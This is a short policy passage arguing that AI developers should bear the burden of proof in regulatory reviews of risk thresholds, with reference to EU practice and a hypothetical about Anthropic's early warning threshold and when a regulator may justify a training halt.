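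When a developer claims that its model has not crossed a risk threshold, the developer should bear the burden of proof in decisions about measures short of a halt. It holds most of the evidence, chooses the tests and benefits if the claim is accepted. The EU already takes this approach when a developer argues that a model trained with a great deal of computing power poses no systemic risk.

The developer must also be able to meet the burden. As with defeaters in a safety case, the reviewer should first have to name a specific weakness and the evidence that would resolve it. The developer would then have to supply that evidence or accept the consequences of crossing the threshold until it did.

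If this rule had applied in August, Anthropic would have had to treat its early warning threshold as crossed and obtain the full external review. It would not have had to stop training. A regulator should need substantial evidence of serious danger to justify a halt, but it shouldn't have to wait until a catastrophe is imminent. If the developer withholds evidence that only it has, the regulator should be free to assume that evidence is unfavourable.
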